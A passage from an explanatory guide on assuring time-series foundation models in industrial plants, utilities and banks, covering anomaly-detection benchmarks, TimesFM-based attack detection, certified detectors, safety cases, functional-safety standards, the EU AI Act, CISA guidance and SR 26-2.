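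Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), set out to fix both the data and the scoring. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets. They removed series with obvious flaws and tuned 40 detectors on a separate part of the data. They compared ten measures and recommend VUS-PR, which calculates precision and recall at every possible alarm threshold, gives partial credit for alarms close to an anomaly's edges, and averages the results over a range of tolerances. A perfect detector scores 1. *TAB* (2025), a later benchmark also meant to fix the datasets and procedures, covers 1,635 single-variable series and 29 multivariate datasets.

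The new measures also have weaknesses. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could come within 90% of the best of six real detectors on 250 series. A single random attempt did so on at most 11% of series under any of the new measures. The best of 41 attempts did so on 98% of series under affiliation-F1, 60% under VUS-ROC and 8% under VUS-PR. An operator should therefore ask a vendor how many runs the reported score was chosen from.

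VUS-PR also depends on the tolerance. Sylligardos and colleagues found that random anomaly scores get an average VUS-PR of 0.03 on TSB-AD with no tolerance and 0.16 with a tolerance of up to 128 time steps. They propose choosing the tolerance separately for each anomaly, which lowers the random result to 0.04. A published VUS-PR is hard to interpret without the random result at the same tolerance setting.

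Even a sound benchmark is a poor guide to the number of false alarms at a plant, because anomalies are much more common in the test data than in operation. According to the project page of *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), 12.7% of readings in SWaT, a set of records from a water-treatment plant, are abnormal. A detector that flags 90% of abnormal readings and 0.1% of normal ones would have a precision of 99% on those data. At the same rates, only one alarm in 800 would be real in the plant with 500 sensors. The operator should convert each detector's advertised performance to false alarms per day before comparing detectors.

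### Foundation models and simple detectors

An operator can use a forecasting model as a detector by comparing each forecast with the reading that follows and treating a large error as a sign of trouble. Early results were poor. *Time Series Foundational Models* (2024) concluded that statistical and deep-learning methods were more accurate and efficient than the foundation models.

Liu and Paparrizos found more mixed results. On single-variable series, more than half of the 12 best detectors were statistical. The best was Sub-PCA, which describes short stretches of a series by a few common patterns and flags the stretches that don't fit. On isolated-point anomalies, however, TimesFM came first and Chronos third. Both models did badly on long anomalies, where the context fills up with abnormal readings and the forecasts start to follow them.

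*HieraNTP* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, shows the same pattern. It compared detectors on 16 datasets in November. The table gives the VUS-PR for four of these datasets, ordered by average anomaly length. The lengths come from the TSB-AD project page. "Moving variance" measures only how much recent readings vary. TimeRCD is a foundation model pretrained specifically to detect anomalies.

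| Dataset | Average anomaly (readings) | Moving variance | Chronos | TimesFM | TimeRCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo web traffic | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| TODS, artificial series | 19 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| IOPS, web-service indicators | 49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| SMAP spacecraft | 196 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The two forecasting models do very well on Yahoo, the benchmark that Wu and Keogh mostly solved with one line of code. On the longer anomalies, they do about as well as moving variance or worse. Li and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that help to explain this. One found that simple local statistics can closely reproduce foundation models' errors. The other found that a lasting fault becomes predictable, so the errors concentrate at its start and end. In a plant, a forecaster may therefore detect when a pump starts to fail and then treat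 the failing pump as normal, so the monitor should hold an alarm until somebody clears it.

Pretraining for the task seems to help. In *Anlu* (2026), TimeRCD had an average rank of 2.6 over ten datasets on one measure, compared with 9.7 for the forecasting model Time-MoE.

Adapting a general model to one plant helps too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normality Constraint Learning* that foundation models are too good at predicting unusual patterns, so anomalies don't stand out. They add a small module that pulls the model's output towards what is normal at one site. Training it takes five normal samples and about two seconds. Across ten datasets, the average VUS-PR of eight foundation models ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 without the module and from 0.28 to 0.34 with it. However, more than two fifths of the total gain came from one dataset, SWaT, so an operator may see a much smaller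 improvement.

Li and colleagues' own method trains a classifier on labelled anomalies, using 2,496 measures of how a single-variable series departs from its forecast. On TSB-AD, its VUS-PR is 12.0% higher than the strongest competitor's for single-variable series and 15.5% higher for multivariate ones. However, few plants have many labelled faults. The tested version also uses readings from after each moment it scores, so it suits the analysis of past records better than live alarms.

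Simple methods are still hard to beat, as *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) argues for linear models fitted in one step. A sensible approach is to start with a simple detector, inject faults from the maintenance log into the plant's own records, and switch to a foundation model only if it catches more of these faults at the same number of false alarms per day.

### Detecting attacks without a plant model

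Detectors for tampering usually depend on equations for the plant, which many operators lack. A study from June 2026, *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, uses TimesFM in place of the equations, with no training on the plant. It works in three phases:

1. During a warm-up, the software collects enough readings to fill TimesFM's context.
2. Over a period known to be free of attacks, it compares each one-step forecast with the next reading and estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the residuals.
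3. From then on, it calculates g at every step and raises an alarm if g exceeds the chi-squared threshold. It adds new readings to the context only when there is no alarm, so that false data do not affect later forecasts.

The researchers compared this with a conventional detector that had the plant's equations. Their first test was a simulated mass on a spring with three sensors, in which the attacker replaced the live readings with a recording. TimesFM raised alarms continuously from 20 steps after the attack began, while the conventional detector raised them for only three steps. With no attack, TimesFM's false-alarm rate was 0.5%, against 2.8% for the conventional detector. The researchers had set the conventional detector's threshold using a formula meant to give a rate of 0.5%, so the formula was inaccurate even in a simulation.

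The second test simulated a power grid with 14 buses and 34 measurements. TimesFM raised alarms throughout the replayed recording, while the conventional detector raised them only near the start. The conventional detector also missed an attack designed with full knowledge of the plant, which TimesFM detected in all ten trials. In a preliminary single-sensor test, an attack had 91 times less effect on the plant's estimated state when the attacker had to get past both detectors. The researchers therefore propose adding TimesFM as a second layer to existing detectors, which seems right.

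The main limitation is that each channel is forecast separately. The covariance matrix captures how the errors usually vary together, but the forecasts ignore physical links between measurements, such as the balance of power at each bus. An operator should therefore keep a separate check on these links.

The attack-free period was also short. On the grid, the software had 200 time steps to estimate 595 variances and covariances, and the researchers attribute a slightly raised false-alarm rate to this. Freezing the context during an alarm is also a problem if the plant has really changed, for example because of a new pump. The forecasts then continue from old readings, and the alarm may not stop until somebody resets it. All of these results come from simulation.

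### Certified detectors

A detector is itself a model that somebody could manipulate to hide a fault or cause false alarms. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to certify individual verdicts. A certificate gives 99.9% confidence that no change to the input up to a certain size would alter the verdict.

The method runs the detector on 1,000 copies of the same input, each with different random noise, and uses the median score. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, which limits how far the median can move. If the change is half as large as the noise, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original scores. When both percentiles are on the same side of the alarm threshold, no change of that size can move the median across it.

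Ordinary distance is a poor way to compare signals, because shifting a series by one time step can change every reading without changing its meaning. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the guarantee to *dynamic time warping*, which lines up two series by stretching them slightly in time before comparing them. The conversion is conservative, and a signal that varies a lot within a few steps gets no certificate.

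The study tested three detectors. None was a foundation model, but the method works with any detector that produces a score. The share of inputs that received a certificate ranged from 11% to 99.9%. Under attacks based on time warping, F1 scores on four datasets were 7 to 19 percentage points higher than with an earlier kind of certificate. The study uses point-adjusted F1, so the scores themselves are probably inflated.

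A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but the verdict may still be wrong. On credit-card data, one detector had certificates for 99.86% of inputs, while its F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003. A detector that never raises an alarm could be certified on every input. The method also takes a lot of computation. At 1,000 runs per check, the plant with 500 sensors would need 720 million runs a day, so the method is more practical for a few critical signals, or for checking an alarm that would shut down the plant.

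### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand who will respond and what they will do.

| What the monitor finds | Who acts | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the envelope | Software | Withhold the forecast, or switch to the fallback controller |
| One very large residual | Control-room operator | Compare the reading with a second sensor or a gauge |
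| A cumulative-sum alarm | Plant engineer | Inspect the meter and look for recent changes to the plant |
| Poor calibration | Engineer responsible for the model | Return to the earlier forecasting method until the cause is clear |
| Repeated guard interventions | Shift supervisor | Take the model out of control of the equipment |

Software must switch a fast-acting controller to its fallback, while a person can decide whether to stop using a day-ahead forecast. In both cases, the operator should write down the condition for falling back before the model goes into service, when there is no pressure to keep production going. The condition for returning to the model should be stricter, such as a week of good forecasts made in the background.

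Running a simple baseline alongside the model, such as a repeat of last week's load, helps to find the cause of growing errors. Suppose the model's average error rises from 20 to 40 MW. If the baseline's error has also doubled, the load has probably become harder to predict. If the baseline's error hasn't changed, the cause is more likely to be the model, its covariates or the software that prepares its inputs. A new meter can still look like a real change in load, as in the TS-Fault tests, so somebody also has to check the maintenance log.

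### When to test again

An operator who uses a model through a cloud service may not know that the vendor has changed it. To check, the operator can store a few hundred inputs with their outputs and rerun the inputs every week. A forecasting model that calculates its quantiles directly, without random sampling, should return the same numbers apart from rounding. If it does not, the weights or the surrounding software have changed.

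How much testing to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining or from the vendor | All accuracy, calibration and fault tests; for a controller, the search for failures in simulation |
| A new sensor, or new software for filling gaps | Fault injection and input checks |
| New equipment or a new grid layout | The hazard analysis and the operating envelope, then tests under the new conditions |
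| A new guard or fallback | Deliberate triggering of the fallback |
| No known change, but lasting drift | Accuracy and calibration on recent months |

New weights also make the monitor's settings out of date, because the residual limits, covariance matrix and conformal thresholds all describe the old model's errors. If the new model is twice as accurate and the limits stay the same, a fault has to be twice as large relative to normal errors before anyone notices. Running both versions side by side for several weeks provides the data for new limits while the old version's outputs remain the ones in use.

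Retraining is sometimes the wrong response to drift. If a meter has been reading low for three months, a model retrained on those months will treat the low readings as normal. The operator's own actions can also distort the data. Suppose staff repeatedly responded to overload forecasts by slowing down car charging, which prevented the overloads. The record then contains moderate loads on high-risk evenings, and a model trained on it will predict moderate loads on the next such evening. The operator should log every intervention and either leave those hours out of the training data or include the intervention as a covariate.

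Small updates can add up, as ESMA warns about trading algorithms. Ten updates that each lower the forecast peak by 1% together lower it by almost 10%. Each new version therefore needs to be compared with the last version that went through the full set of tests, as well as the one just before it.

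## Making the safety argument and meeting the rules

By this stage the operator has a hazard analysis, test scores, a guard and alarms. Somebody still has to decide whether these justify putting the model into service, and test reports alone don't show how each result bears on the harms the operator wants to prevent. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

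The safety case starts with a claim that could be false, such as "the pressure exceeds 8 bar less than once in 100,000 hours". The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are conditions that the argument depends on but the evidence doesn't establish, such as the good condition of a valve that another company maintains. The doubts are known reasons the argument might fail, each with a note of what the operator has done about it. The doubts are the easiest part to leave out, because people who write a safety case usually want the system approved.

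### AMLAS and pretrained models

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a widely used method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), in 2021. It covers the machine-learning component's part of a safety case and starts from a completed hazard analysis of the whole system. Each of its six stages produces one part of the argument. The last column of the table shows how the stages apply to a pretrained model.

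| Stage | What the operator has to argue | Difficulty with a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component has a defined role and a defined share of the system's safety requirements | None; this depends on the plant |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model follow from those on the system | Little; the operator writes them |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The developer chose the pretraining data without knowing the plant |
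| 4. Learning | The design and training suit the requirements | The developer finished both before the operator had any requirements |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept from its developers | Little for ordinary conditions; rare ones have few records |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them as part of the system, which can tolerate its errors | Depends on the guard and the monitoring |

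The method suits a network built for one purpose. With a foundation model, the operator can describe the pretraining data and design only as far as the developer has published them, and cannot argue that anyone chose them with this plant's hazards in mind. Further training on the plant's own records partly makes up for this, but the safety argument still depends mostly on verification and deployment. It therefore needs stronger evidence from those stages than the argument for a purpose-built network does.

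### A forecaster that advises and a controller that acts

Suppose a utility uses a load forecaster to help a planner set the next day's limits on car charging at a substation. Suppose also that a chemical plant wants a learned controller to operate a tank's inlet valve. Outlines of the two safety cases might look like this.

| | Load forecaster | Tank controller |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Planning with the forecasts leads to no more overloads than the present method | The pressure exceeds 8 bar less than once in 100,000 hours |
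| Argument | The forecasts are at least as good when overloads are likely, a planner reviews them, and a relay protects the transformer if both are wrong | A guard corrects unsafe commands, and an independent trip closes a separate valve if the guard fails |
| Main evidence | A year of forecasts scored by date, with hot days separate; calibration of the quantile in use; fault-injection results | Simulated runs in a loop; tests of the guard on the real valve; records of trip tests |
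| Assumptions | The relay works; the planner has time to question a forecast | The trip shares no sensor, power supply or software with the controller |
| Doubts | The test year had only 20 hot days; planners may stop checking | The simulator may leave out a valve that sticks when cold |

The forecaster's claim is much easier to support because it is a comparison. The utility can run the present and new methods on the same days and count how often each would have allowed an overload. This is enough only if the present method is acceptable. The utility also needs evidence that the planner would reject a bad forecast. If the planner accepted all 365 of last year's forecasts, the log does not provide that evidence.

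The controller's claim is absolute, and its errors reach the tank without anyone reading them first. It therefore needs several kinds of evidence that the forecaster does not:

- **Behaviour in a loop.** The operator needs the results of a search for failures and of separate random runs with realistic inputs.
- **The guard's model of the plant.** Staff have to measure how fast the pressure rises and how fast the valve closes, and measure again after maintenance.
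- **Timing.** The case has to state the longest delay between a sensor reading and a movement of the valve.
- **Recovery.** The fallback has to work from the most difficult states in which it might take over.
- **Access.** CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving anything outside lasting access to it. An advisory forecaster can work this way. If a controller runs outside that network, it has to send commands back in, so the operator must show who else could use the same path.

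### How much a clean record proves

The operator might hope to support the controller's claim by running it for a long time without a failure. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

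To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the operator therefore needs 300,000 hours without one.

| Failure rate to be shown | Hours without a failure | Time at one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

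If a single failure occurs along the way, the third row rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

A hundred identical plants could collect 300,000 hours in four months, but those hours would not be independent, because the plants would all run the same weights and one heat wave could affect many of them at once. Even at a single plant, hours may not be independent. If all the hours in a day succeed or fail together, the plant would need 300,000 days, or 821 years, to show that at most one hour in 100,000 is a failure.

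A simulator running at 1,000 times real speed covers 300,000 hours in less than two weeks. The result bounds failures only in the simulator, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the simulator fails whenever the plant would.

New weights also restart the count of operating hours. If a vendor updates a controller every quarter, each version runs for at most 2,190 hours. Even a quarter without failures shows only that they occur less than about once in 730 hours, or once a month.

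### Putting the safety function in a simpler component

These numbers are a strong reason to base the safety claim on a simpler component. Suppose the plant runs for 3,000 hours without activating the trip, which shows that the controller and its guard need it at most once in 1,000 hours. About 300 successful tests then show that the trip fails at most once in 100 activations. If the two kinds of failure are independent, they occur together at most once in 100,000 hours. At ten trip tests a day, the plant can collect all of this evidence in four months instead of 34 years.

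Each bound has 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies. For example, a test that triggers the switch electrically would not detect a blocked pipe that keeps pressure from reaching the switch.

Engineers can also examine a pressure switch in ways they cannot examine a neural network, because the switch has a short list of known failures and its maker may have records from thousands of units. Under IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, an operator may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours unless that system itself meets the standard. A learned controller therefore gets no more credit for reducing risk than any other ordinary controller, and a separate protection layer has to provide the remaining risk reduction.

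The usual reply is that a trip protects only against the harm it was designed to prevent. A charging controller may keep a transformer below its temperature limit all year and still run it 6 °C hotter than before. According to the IEC's loading guide, ordinary paper insulation ages twice as fast for every 6 °C rise, so it would last half as long without any alarm going off. A load forecast that is always slightly low costs a utility money every day but may never cause an overload.

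The reply is right, but harms of this sort are much easier to detect statistically because they occur all the time. Suppose the daily difference in the cost of buying power between the new forecasts and the old ones has a standard deviation of 5%. If buying power with the new forecasts really costs 2% more on average, 39 independent days of data give the utility an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The safety case should therefore have a second group of claims, about wear, cost and unfair treatment of customers, with measured averages as evidence. This works only for harms that someone has thought to measure. For the transformer, that means recording the temperature of its hottest point, not just whether it stayed below the limit.

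### Functional-safety standards and grid rules

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems and the basis for IEC 61511, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 below 1 in 100 million. Running for 34 years without a failure would only just show that a function meets SIL 1, the lowest level. The 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and has no method for approving a pretrained network.

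ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies uses of AI by how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. The tank controller with an independent trip would fall into a middle category, because it is not part of the safety function but can affect it by making the trip act more often. If the plant removed the trip and relied on the controller, the controller would fall into the strictest category. The report also classifies AI technology by whether existing standards are enough to assure it, and a large pretrained network clearly does not belong in the class for which they are.

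TR 5469 is descriptive and sets no requirements for operators. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to provide those requirements. An operator should check the status of each part of TS 22440 in the ISO catalogue before citing it in a contract, since drafts can change. CISA and its partners noted in December 2025 that international AI standards were mostly written for office computing and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards used in critical infrastructure.

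In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) mandatory standards mostly concern the work that grid operators must do, whatever software they use. For instance, a transmission operator must ensure that the grid's current state is assessed at least every 30 minutes. This duty remains if a learned power-flow model used for the assessment fails, so the operator needs another way to complete it on time. Other NERC standards require utilities to control software changes on important systems and to manage risks from suppliers.

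### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes a second route to high-risk status, for safety components of products that already need a third-party assessment under EU product law.

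Neither set of duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider who follows these harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply, but by October only the standard on quality management had been published. Standards bodies are still working on the rest, which are the most relevant to a forecaster or a controller.

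An advisory forecaster probably falls outside the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that do not perform a direct protective function. A model that decides when to disconnect an overloaded line performs such a function, but one that helps a planner schedule charging does not. The Act's recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, so a forecaster that sets off pressure alarms may well count as one.

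The tank controller is harder to classify. Its purpose is production, and the trip provides the protection. But the Act's 2024 definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people or property, and a controller with a weak guard could meet that definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. An operator who relies on the exclusion should therefore record the reasons, including the evidence that the trip is independent.

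For a high-risk system, most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. These duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A *deployer*, who uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer who substantially modifies a system or repurposes it for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This matters for foundation models such as Chronos-2, which was not built to protect substations. A utility that used it for that purpose would probably become the provider and need to document data the utility never saw.

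Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. In the 2024 text, the grace period ends if the system's design changes significantly, so an operator should not count on it for a model that will be retrained every few months.

### What the nine agencies recommend

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary, but it applies directly to plants and covers numerical models as well as language models. It recommends that operators first ask whether an established technology would do the job.

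The agencies recommend testing first on purpose-built equipment, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. The operator should then test on realistic systems outside production, including real hardware connected to a simulated process, before putting the AI into production for further tests. This order suits the tank controller well because a hardware test can expose delays and sticking valves that the simulator left out. The agencies do not specify how many tests are enough or what failure rate would be acceptable.

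For oversight, the agencies recommend that the operator keep an inventory of every AI component and everything that depends on one. They also recommend logging inputs and outputs with times, under an identity that distinguishes the AI's actions from those of staff and other machines. An investigator could use such a log to find out whether a person or the model closed a valve. The agencies call it an open question whether explanation tools are adequate for operational technology.

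The advice on failsafes is the most useful for a safety case. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies point out that AI creates new ways for the whole plant to fail, which existing safety procedures and incident plans should cover. They state that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

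Their worked example leaves much to the operator. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It requires only that false alarms be "rare" and sets no limit on missed failures, although a missed failure could be the more serious error. An operator would have to set numerical limits for both before the example could support a safety case.

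### US banks and SR 26-2

Banks have had guidance on numerical models for much longer. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable requirements, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

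SR 26-2 describes three parts of validation: examining whether the model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the regulators accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical, which makes the guidance easier to apply to a pretrained network. They also expect "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to change something. Banks should also consider risk across all their models together, because several may depend on the same data or method. This matters especially for foundation models. If a bank's cash, fraud and trading forecasts all came from one pretrained model, one weakness could affect all three.

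A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The text defines neither term, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a pretrained forecaster that samples possible futures. The original Chronos was generative in a technical sense, because it drew each future value from predicted probabilities, much as a language model draws the next word. The footnote does not limit the exclusion to text or images.

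The case for including it is stronger. A forecaster meets the definition of a model in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Banks have estimated losses for decades by simulating thousands of random futures, and under the same footnote, the principles apply to traditional quantitative models. Random sampling alone therefore can't make a model "generative".

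The most sensible reading is that the rules cover a forecaster if the bank uses its samples to calculate numbers, such as the cash it will need on the worst day in a hundred. Chronos-2 is more clearly covered because it calculates its quantiles directly. TradeFM is closer to being excluded because its end product is an artificial stream of orders. A model that can place trades without approval might also count as agentic.

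The answer makes little practical difference, because SR 26-2 leaves a bank's own governance to determine the controls for excluded tools. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, issued a framework for examiners that is aimed more at generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026), which calls AI "Super Intelligence" following an executive order, suggests classifying systems by consequences, autonomy and human oversight instead of technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced one that drafts internal documents. Under this approach, whether a forecast triggers a trade matters more than whether the model drew samples.

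Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that this framework creates no enforceable requirements either. But Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reports that routine examinations now cover AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches. The rules may also change, since the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI.

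### What to demand from the vendor of a closed model

A buyer who cannot see a model's weights or training data still has to support the safety case. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects a bank to understand a product's design, development data and performance, and to check its results in use. CISA and its partners recommend settling these matters in the contract. The table combines their advice with problems found in tests of numerical models.

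| What to ask for | Why it matters | What to do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining datasets and their end dates | The test series may have been among them | Test on private records or new readings |
| A fixed version, and notice before any change | Test results apply only to the weights tested | Rerun stored inputs every week and keep the old method ready |
| Actual error and false-alarm rates, by condition | A relative improvement can hide a poor starting point | Run the model in the background on the plant's own data |
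| How the software rescales data and fills gaps | The same fault can be harmless or serious depending on these steps | Inject faults into raw readings sent through the whole service |
| Notice of any sign that the model can give bad advice | Another customer may find a failure first | There is no good substitute |
| A switch for the AI features, and operation without the internet | The plant must be able to run without the vendor | Use the model only for advice |

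The buyer can replace most of the missing evidence by testing, at some expense. But testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor in the pretraining data, and it cannot show what went wrong at other plants.

Small utilities have little power to negotiate with a large cloud company, but some rules strengthen their position. NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to have a process for obtaining notice of security incidents and known vulnerabilities from the vendors of their more important systems. The standard concerns security, so it would not cover a forecast that is badly calibrated on hot days. Article 25 of the AI Act is broader and requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Most suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt.

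Open weights solve some of these problems, because an operator who downloads Chronos-2 can keep one version for years, run it offline and test it as often as necessary. But no vendor has promised to report failures or answer an investigator's questions, so the operator has to do that work or pay somebody else to do it.
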